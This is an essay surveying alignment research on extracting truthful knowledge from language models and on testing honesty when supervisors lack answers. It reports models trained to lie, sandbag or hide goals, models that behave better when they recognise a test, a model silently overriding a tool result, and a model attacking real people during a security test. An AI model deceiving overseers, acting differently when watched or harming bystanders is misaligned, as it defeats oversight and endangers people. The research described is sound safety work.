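Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained the name Alice. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model calls 31 + 46 = 87 true for Bob and false for Alice. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only looks for words like "not" and "nobody". The researchers wanted the mistakes to follow a pattern, as a person's might, rather than be random. They fine-tuned eight open models, none with more than 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 quirky models.

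They then trained probes on the models' activations using only Alice's questions. On those questions, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one, the same ambiguity as in the vault example. On Bob's questions, the two answers differ. Random guessing would score 0.5, as in the test with malicious computer commands.

The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in score between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. The paper reports that the best method recovered 75% of the difference between those two scores. Unsupervised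 probes recovered 54%.

The researchers also confirmed that the model still had the knowledge after fine-tuning. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's.

Language models process text in a series of layers, and the results depended on which layer the probe used. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to give. Someone without the correct answers to Bob's questions couldn't tell which kind of probe they had. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the layer using only Alice's questions, taking the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe. They chose this rule partly because they had seen that middle layers worked better, so the correct answers that were supposed to be hidden had some influence on the method.

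They also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded the outputs $x$ of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, which gave them a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ (a record of how the outputs vary together). For a new question, they measured

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

which is large when the outputs form an unusual combination. The best version scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and the researchers had given it no examples of Bob. A warning like this would be useful to a supervisor who has other ways to investigate.

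### The vault as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into thousands of short Python programs. Each begins with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then take several actions, and the program ends with three measurements: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and tampers with the other two measurements. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

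The researchers built 5,000 trusted programs from 29 kinds of action that never fake the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones that could also include 76 other kinds. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. A model learned to predict the measurements for every program, without any information about where the diamond was in the untrusted ones. A detection method then had to rate programs where the diamond was still present above programs with faked measurements.

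One method was to train a probe to detect when measurements disagree. If the hardness test finds a diamond and the shine test doesn't, someone has probably tampered with the tests and only partly succeeded. The researchers hoped the probe would also detect tampering that had falsified every measurement.

Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a probe trained on correct answers. The disagreement method did best on a set of stories in which an AI either makes a required profit or fakes it, but it was far from perfect. A probe trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it rated the fakes above the real successes. No method helped much on the last of the four datasets, where the task was to judge whether code was correct and the only measurements were a few test results. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem developers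 will soon face, and the vault the least realistic. But their models also predicted the test results poorly, so the models may have been too weak at analyzing code for any method to work.

This design leaves us less certain of what a model knows than the quirky models do. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the programs and did not train a model to lie. As Mallen and colleagues point out, nobody had trained the correct answers into the models either.

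### Five kinds of lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared many such techniques on five kinds of falsehood. It counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

| Setting | What the model lies about | Planted? | Evidence that it knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
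| MASK | Facts that its assigned role gives it a reason to misstate | No | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | Answers that the user plans to misuse | No | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Maths problems, unless the prompt contains a password | Yes | Answers correctly with the password |
| Secret instruction | Whether it is following an instruction written in code | Yes | Follows the instruction |
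| Hidden goal | Its aim of exploiting flaws in reward models | Yes | Reveals the goal under some unusual prompts |

The two unplanted cases came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. Training a model to give false answers did not always establish whether it believed them. The password-locked model might have come to believe its wrong answers, so the researchers tested it by having it write the user's next message. These messages pointed out a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions but also after 40% of correct ones, which is only moderate evidence that the model did not believe its wrong answers.

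The researchers didn't let any method use correct answers or examples from the test settings, because nobody would have these for questions that people can't check. The most effective training used unrelated conversations in which a model admitted that it had deceptive instructions or had lied earlier. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary code, instructions or web text helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from further training weakening the planted behaviour.

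Lie detection was harder to improve. The simplest method, quoting a conversation back to the model and asking whether it contained anything false, scored 0.82 on the same scale, and the best method scored 0.88. Probes did poorly; on one test of deception, a probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 0.70, although other researchers had reported 0.96 for a similar probe on a Llama model. Mallen and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, because they trained and tested their probes on the same kind of question, while the Anthropic probes were trained on one kind of deception and tested on another.

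The 0.82 is surprising because the researchers had trained three of the models to lie. These models did not reliably defend their lies when asked about them in a separate conversation. The training had taught them to say something false in one situation, but not to maintain it in every situation.

Anthropic's later lie detectors were trained mostly on lies that nobody had planted, and they carried over poorly to new types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found lies by looking for contradictions between a model's neutral answers and its answers under pressure, much as in MASK. This made the lies more natural but harder to identify. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels using all the available information, about a quarter changed.

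Some of the supposed lies may not have been lies. In one setting, the researchers used examples to teach a model that a star marked the correct option, then starred a wrong one. The model chose that option and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star, but it may have had no access to the real reason for its choice. In another setting, a model playing a company's spokesperson may have held different beliefs while in the role.

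The detectors also seemed to learn the surface features of particular types of lie. Training them on cases where models falsely denied one ability helped them catch models that deliberately played bad chess, which also involves claiming to be unable to do something. Training them on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

### Putting activations into words

A probe scores one property, chosen beforehand. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these oracles on about a million examples. The examples were questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words just before or after the activations the oracle received.

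To give the oracle an activation $v$, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a marked place in the prompt:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and sets its length to 1, and multiplying by the length of $h$ gives it the same length as $h$. Activations of very different sizes can then go through the same oracle.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, including 20 that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On another task, in which a model followed a coded instruction and hid that it was doing so, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The oracles were not trained on activations from any of these models.

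These successes don't seem to carry over easily to other uses. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently make things up when asked for detail. Many apparent successes also have a simpler explanation, *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near the activation and answers from that. Anyone who could read the text could do the same. Planted secrets help rule this out, because an oracle can't find a secret word by reconstructing text that doesn't contain it.

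Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions and gave the oracle activations from several layers. Its answers became more specific and contained less made-up information, but the researchers say they still often contain some. In their version of the secret-word game, single answers were right 47% of the time. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on raised this to 94%, but left an answer in only 19% of cases.

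Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for questions with known answers. They trained two models together. One describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description $z$ alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

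where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the error larger. But nothing in the formula requires each claim to be true, and the descriptions often include invented details. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

The researchers tried the method on a version of the hidden-goal model from Anthropic's earlier tests. An AI investigator given these descriptions, but none of the training data, could discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. The method also helped with behaviour nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later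 found examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the response in its original language.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, and the researchers took this to mean that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A different method of tracing the model's calculations also showed that it had relied on its own earlier answer. Nobody can directly check whether the descriptions were right about deception, because the researchers hadn't planted any deception in the model.

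### Are planted falsehoods easier to find?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave changes that are unusually easy to detect. A method could then succeed by picking up traces of the fine-tuning, but fail on falsehoods that came from ordinary training. Because of this concern, Karvonen and colleagues ran two of their three secret-keeping tests on models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary conversation.

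Mallen and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They made most of their quirky models with a technique that changes the weights only slightly. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, their best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%. The drop is small, and both versions had planted quirks.

Researchers who plant a falsehood in a model also have a copy of the model from before they planted it. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and then used it on the altered one. If a model picked up a falsehood during pretraining, there would be no such copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the hidden-goal model itself, which is closer to what a developer would have to do.

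*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports the most direct test, using Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked 90 questions on censored topics and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Several methods worked well at drawing out these facts, including honesty training on unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen model's answers included 26% of the facts without help and 73% after this training. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have known those facts.

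The censored models were also good at judging their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model classified it almost as accurately as an uncensored one did. So models can also fail to defend a lie in a new context when the lie wasn't planted for research. Probes worked too, although their training data was unrelated to censorship. It consisted of pairs in which the model made the same statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to give false information. For one of the two models, these probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its answers, which is better than Anthropic's probes did.

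Other methods did not work on both sets of models. On the secret-keeping models, the best method using only conversation was to have the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". On the censored Qwen models, having the model write the user's message lowered honesty. A developer who had chosen a method by its score on planted secrets would have picked one that made the Qwen models less honest.

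Censorship is still an imperfect example of ordinary training. The developers taught these models to avoid certain facts, so the falsehoods were deliberate, though not planted for research. The researchers also preferred questions the models sometimes answered truthfully, which may have favoured knowledge that was easy to bring out. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat was enough to make the answers more honest, which suggests the censorship was rather weak.

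Anthropic's five settings don't show that planted lies are always easier either. The best combination of methods reached honesty rates of about 80% or more on both unplanted settings and on the secret instruction. It did worse on the password lock and the hidden goal, both planted. But the settings differed in many other ways, and the researchers included MASK partly because they expected its lies to be easy to detect.

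A human simulator would be a harder case than any of these. If asked in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer was true, it would again say what its evaluator believes, so the method that scored 0.82 would not detect its false answers. Researchers could also try to produce this behaviour by training a model to stand by the same falsehoods in every context. Wang and colleagues put little effort into building such models and left that to later work.

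## How well does simulated ignorance match the real thing?

The experiments use questions that somebody can answer, and a model may behave differently when nobody can answer the question. Most of the differences between the two situations probably make the results look more encouraging than they should, though at least one could bias the results in either direction.

### Answers that somebody has already written down

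When people know an answer, someone has usually written it down, and a language model may have been trained on that text. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained simple science questions much like those in one of their test sets. Their weak supervisor may therefore have needed only to prompt a kind of answer that had appeared many times in that data. If a model worked out something that no person knows, its training data would contain no such examples, and its knowledge might be much harder to elicit.

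Christiano had the same doubt about his French experiment, since honest answers about French sentences resemble text the model has already read. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he suggested using a model that plays the video game StarCraft but has never read about it. The model would explain to a person what was happening in a match. Good players could judge the explanations, but the model could not have copied them from anyone.

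The random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o also meet this condition, since no text contained them.

Burns and colleagues replied in part with an experiment on images. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The researchers used AlexNet's labels to train a probe on each student's activations, then tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

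| Student | AlexNet alone | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, although neither had learned from human descriptions of images. Weak supervision can therefore draw out knowledge that a model did not get from such descriptions. But the more capable student recovered a smaller share of the gap, and the categories were still ones that people had invented for things they can see. The students were also unlikely to become human simulators, because image models do not learn what people say.

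Burns and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best when the model has seen similar text before. With their largest models, five correct examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. If their suspicion is right, we should discount Hase and colleagues' results with easy examples in the prompt more heavily than their results with fine-tuning.

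Burns and colleagues thought their extra training on the text of chatbot replies might also have caused leakage, because some replies may have come from people or stronger models. They suggested collecting replies only from weaker models in future.

### Mistakes that are too hard to copy

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they will have read so much human writing. But nobody trained GPT-4 to predict the mistakes of a small language model. Copying the supervisor may therefore be harder for a student in today's experiments than for a future model, which would make the results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues call this problem *imitation saliency*, meaning that the supervisor's likely answer may stand out much more inside a future model.

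Larger students may have copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes only because they are bad at predicting small models. If so, that trend could reverse when the supervisor is a person, because a model can often guess a person's verdict. In the test where students could read the supervisor's verdict in the question, they recovered almost none of the gap. A person's verdict wouldn't be in the question, and the experiments don't show how much being able to guess it would matter.

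Christiano expected models like GPT-3 to fail for more ordinary reasons, but wrote that if they generalised well, he would start to see the human simulator as the main reason for pessimism. Good results with current models can therefore rule out the ordinary failures but provide little evidence about the human simulator.

Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether children of about eight, supervising the strongest models available, would produce results similar to those from weak model supervisors. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and about people, so they may be able to predict a child's mistakes. Experiments on debate and sandwiching use human judges, but most don't then train the model on the judges' verdicts, which is when copying the judges' mistakes would become a problem.

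### Mistakes that everybody makes

Experiments with novices involve mistakes that experts can correct, as a doctor can correct someone who thinks that antibiotics cure colds. These experiments may be a poor guide to what happens when experts make the same mistake and nobody can correct it.

One reason is that novices often disagree with one another. Suppose three supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and settle each question by majority vote. If their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote corrects none of them and is still right only 70% of the time. Combining people's answers helped with Bowman and colleagues' timed stories, but it would not have helped if everyone had misunderstood the stories in the same way.

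Simulated ignorance can also differ from real ignorance in the model's pretraining text. When novices supervise a model, that text usually includes writing by experts who contradict them. If everyone holds the same mistaken belief, both the pretraining text and the supervisors' labels support it.

When specialists are mistaken, the answer key they produce will contain the same mistake. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and diet. Research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. If researchers in 1975 had asked people with no medical training to supervise a model, then had specialists score its answers, the specialists would have marked down a model that had somehow worked out the role of bacteria and rewarded one that repeated their own belief. The experiment would therefore have made a human simulator, a model that reports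 what people believe rather than what it knows, look truthful.

Researchers can imitate part of this problem by giving all the supervisors the same mistake. Burns and colleagues did something similar by making labels wrong only on the longest questions, but they acknowledged that people's errors may differ in kind from those of weak models. A model trained on deliberately faulty labels has also still read text by people who don't share the mistake.

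### Questions for which people lack the concepts

Friedl and colleagues use two examples to show how a person can be ignorant of something that an AI knows. In the 1840s, astronomers worked out Neptune's existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Astronomers without his telescope lacked this observation, but they would have understood it at once if he had described it.

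The other example is a drone that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. A person watching the LiDAR feed has the same data as the AI but sees only a cloud of points. They can't tell what objects the points represent, and more data would not help.

An experiment that hides a document creates the same kind of ignorance as in the Neptune example. Novices who supervise answers about surgery or Lojban are more like the person watching the LiDAR feed. In both cases, somebody has the concepts needed to ask the question and recognise a true answer. But a model might know something for which no person has a concept. People could not ask about it directly, and the model might have to distort it to explain it in familiar terms.

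This difference probably also makes results too optimistic, because experimenters can test only concepts that people have, and a language model has learned those concepts from people. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes that a future model will have a concept such as honesty that is natural enough to the model for people to elicit, and that extends to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Their experiments don't test this. Christiano and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this assumption, which is that translating a model's knowledge into human terms may get harder as the model's picture of the world becomes more detailed.

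Christiano also worried that the divisions between grammar, definitions and tone might not resemble the division between questions people can answer and questions they can't, but this concerned him less than leakage. He thought researchers could learn what makes honesty carry over from one category to another, then consider whether the questions people can't answer differ in those respects. Anyone still worried could test models on harder texts, or on technical French that most bilingual people can't translate.

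Giving capable people too little time or information is a weaker remedy. One reader of Cotra's sandwiching proposal objected that this leaves out tasks that people have not developed the right concepts for or could not understand even after years of study.

### Methods chosen with the answers in view

Researchers may keep the correct answers out of training and still use them to decide which method to publish. Suppose they test 20 methods on 100 questions each, and every method would be right 70% of the time in the long run. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 78%. People facing a question that nobody can answer would have no scores to choose by and could not expect the extra eight points.

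Burns and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, when to stop training. A supervisor without the correct answers could stop when the student best matched the weak labels. On language tasks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop raised PGR by a further 10 percentage points. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, this gain was about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Some methods therefore depend less than others on choices that require the correct answers.

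Testing the chosen method on fresh questions, as Burns and colleagues did, keeps lucky results during selection from inflating its score. But fresh questions with known answers can't show whether a method works only on subjects that people understand. Researchers who discard every method that fails on such subjects may be left with methods that depend on leakage. Wen and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this problem when a method that their AI agents developed with unlimited scoring hardly helped a commercial model.

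### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer truthfully because its answer seems likely to be checked, then behave differently when nobody can check it. One obvious clue is whether the question is a textbook question or an open problem, and a model trained on a wide range of text can often tell the difference.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models notice tests, and cheema (2026) discusses the results for its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three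 earlier models.

There is evidence that recognising a test makes models behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. If truthfulness follows the same pattern, a model will look more truthful in experiments than it is in use.

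The opposite may also happen, because a model that thinks nothing is real could behave worse than it would otherwise. That would make a test too pessimistic. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

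These findings concern harmful actions, so they don't settle how recognising a test affects truthfulness. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, even for behaviour in general. Researchers could measure the effect on truthfulness by asking a model the same checkable questions in prompts that look like a test and in prompts that look like ordinary use.

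Experimenters would also need some way to tell whether the model had been fooled, and they often rely on its written reasoning for this. Drawing on its tests of models before release, AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. They are mainly concerned with whether a monitor could catch an AI agent before it does harm. But if models also reveal less about whether they suspect a test, experimenters won't know which results to discount.

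The main response so far has been to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models. Anthropic bases some test scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, so it doesn't rely on realistic tests alone.

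Most of the experiments with ignorant supervisors used older models, so this was probably a minor problem for them. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 20.6% for later experimental models. The problem will matter more when researchers repeat those experiments with current models.

### Fewer experts ahead of the models

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the experts were more than 20 percentage points ahead of the model, but experts' lead over current models is much smaller.

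*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a recent exercise in which people worked on difficult research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. On a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. On another, about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

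Anthropic nevertheless found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work, such as citing barely relevant research and overestimating how new an idea was. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. So specialists can still find important faults in a leading model's work on problems like these. But if the work would take them weeks to reproduce, checking it may also take a long time, and an experiment needs many checked answers.

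As the experts' lead shrinks, their own mistakes distort the scores more. Suppose experts write an answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions and get 90% of it right. A model that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, will match the key on

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

or 86% of the questions. A model that always predicts what the experts would say will match it on 100%, although only 90% of its answers are true. The less truthful model gets the higher score. Researchers who improved their methods using these scores would be training models to simulate experts.

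Researchers can ensure that the experts outperform the model by testing older or smaller models, but these are worse at predicting people and recognising tests, which makes other parts of the simulation less realistic. Researchers can also make the supervisors less capable, as many experiments do, but this doesn't improve the answer key.

Cotra hoped that researchers could do most of the work while experts were still ahead of models. If the same tools helped supervisors in several fields and at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason why they should stop working once models became slightly better than the best people. Her argument is reasonable if only ability changes. But at roughly the point where models overtake experts, human writing no longer contains the answers, and people's shared mistakes go uncorrected. A method that relied on those answers or corrections could start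 to fail there, even if it had succeeded at every level researchers could test.

### The debate over Cotra's proposal

Critics raised several of these concerns in 2021, when Cotra circulated a draft of her proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, commented on it more favourably than she had expected.

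Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, and that the important problem was to find that knowledge inside the model and get the model to use it. He was less hopeful about treating the model as a black box and adjusting it with feedback. He saw sandwiching as the different problem of running a system smarter than its supervisors without letting it fool them. He suggested that researchers could study this by trying to build a system that did not fool gullible people, then having people who were harder to fool check the results. He added that they should not try too many times or use too capable a system, and that the system should not anticipate the check.

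He also warned against assuming that a method that passed such a test would keep working. It might have succeeded only because the AI couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, because the researchers had not pushed it very hard, or because the AI had not changed the world around it. He wanted researchers to state conditions like these openly.

Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasised sandwiching because the problem is concrete and researchers can easily tell whether they have made progress. Burns and colleagues later published the sort of list Yudkowsky had asked for. They assume, for example, that pretrained models will not have long-term goals, and that the first models able to automate AI safety research will be only moderately superhuman, so weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of perhaps 10,000 times in effective computing power.

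Hubinger objected that researchers trying to make GPT-3 good at medical advice would spend most of their time on engineering specific to medicine. He would rather they worked directly on getting it to answer truthfully. Cotra feared this goal would lead people to correct errors anyone could spot, when the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger had not considered this and said it made him more convinced, though he still worried about wasted engineering.

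After Cotra published the proposal, one commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution to sandwiching that worked across different fields without a major conceptual advance. The commenter compared the problem to drawing up a contract, where a business owner who doesn't know the law has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet owners who are also experts in contracts still tend to get better contracts.

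Another participant replied that the owner might do just as well after studying the relevant law for a year. That would be impractical, but AI assistants might provide the same benefit by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thought it was too early to say how hard the problem was, because few people had worked on it.

Results since then fit the commenter's prediction fairly well. None of Burns and colleagues' methods worked in every setting they tested, and debate has helped much less when judges have no shared document to consult. But researchers know about these failures because they had the correct answers, which supports Cotra's case for running the experiments.

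A commenter also objected that the problem might be too easy, since developers could fine-tune GPT-3 on good medical advice written by experts. Cotra replied that a model that imitates people doesn't improve on them, and that a model could sometimes do better than even its evaluators' judgements. The same commenter doubted that sandwiching would work for moral questions, because experts disagree about the answers. That objection is harder to answer, and it limits these experiments to questions on which experts broadly agree.

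The table gives a rough rating of how much each problem affects five kinds of simulation. It omits experiments with planted falsehoods because they have no ignorant supervisor.

| Problem | Novices supervise and experts score | Supervisor can't see a document | Correct labels for easy questions only | Weaker model supervises | Model has read nothing about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text contains the answers | Large | Small if the document is new | Large | Large | Small |
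| Supervisor's mistakes are absent or too hard to copy | Small | Small with human supervisors | Large | Large | Depends on the supervisor |
| Experiment leaves out mistakes that everybody makes | Large | Large | Large | Large | Moderate |
| Somebody already has the concepts | Moderate | Large | Large | Large | Moderate |
| Researchers tune methods on the answers | Moderate, as trials are slow | Moderate | Large | Large, as trials are cheap | Moderate |
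| Current models may recognise the test | Moderate, as people ask in their own words | Moderate | Large with exam questions | Large with exam questions | Moderate |
| Scoring needs experts who are ahead of the model | Large | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Small if researchers invent the facts |

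## What can be tested when no expert knows the answer?

When no expert knows the answer to a question, researchers can sometimes wait until events reveal it, or use a program to check the model's answer. When neither is possible, they can still look for contradictions among the model's answers.

### Waiting for the answer

Nobody can leak the answer to a forecasting question, because it doesn't exist yet. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

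$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Researchers need many forecasts, because an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

These scores can expose a human simulator if the model forecasts better than people do. Suppose the public gives each of ten events a 30% chance, the model privately estimates 60%, and six of them happen. A model that repeats the public's figure gets an average score of 0.33, while one that reports its own estimate gets a better score of 0.24. A poor score could also mean that the model is bad at forecasting. Researchers could estimate the best score the model could achieve by training a copy on questions whose outcomes are already known.

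Waiting for the answers also makes it harder to choose a method to fit them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends recording the question, the available information, the system's configuration and any human contributions before anyone knows the result.

Researchers could save time by asking about events from shortly after the model's training data ended, but that end date can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because they were trained in several stages.

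### Models trained only on old text

Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, suggested going much further back. A "vintage" model learns only from text written before a certain date, so researchers can ask it about later discoveries. With a model trained on text up to 1975, supervisors could mark answers about stomach ulcers according to the medicine of the time, and researchers could then score those answers by what doctors know now. The supervisors' marks would reflect a mistake that nearly all experts shared, and the pretraining text would not contain the correct answer.

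Asking a modern model about old discoveries mostly tests its memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did in his dispute with Lorentz. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them.

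Several groups have built vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese text from before 1840. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest English one, talkie, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built another and asked five such models about 1,744 historical events (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The table shows how often each model could add correct information about an event, even if it got the year wrong.

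| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column suggests that the models picked up little modern knowledge, but a leak would hardly have shown in the weakest models, which had learned almost nothing about their own period either. Leaks are also hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues found that library records sometimes date a journal by its first issue, so volumes published much later passed their filter, and TypewriterLM learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details about the United Nations and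 the division of Germany. They also found that modern transcription software tends to insert modern facts into old texts.

One popular check is to measure whether descriptions of events are more surprising to a model when the events happened after its cutoff. Surprise does rise for Talkie, but *Lüshi-1840* reports that it also rose for models of older text that had no such cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. Rising surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data contained nothing from after its cutoff.

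Attempts to get later discoveries out of these models have mostly failed. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin 张佳欣, 2026) describes how Michael Hla gave a model trained on text from before 1900 some observations that later led to quantum theory. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics. Talkie did slightly better with computer programming. Given a few example programs, it wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding program.

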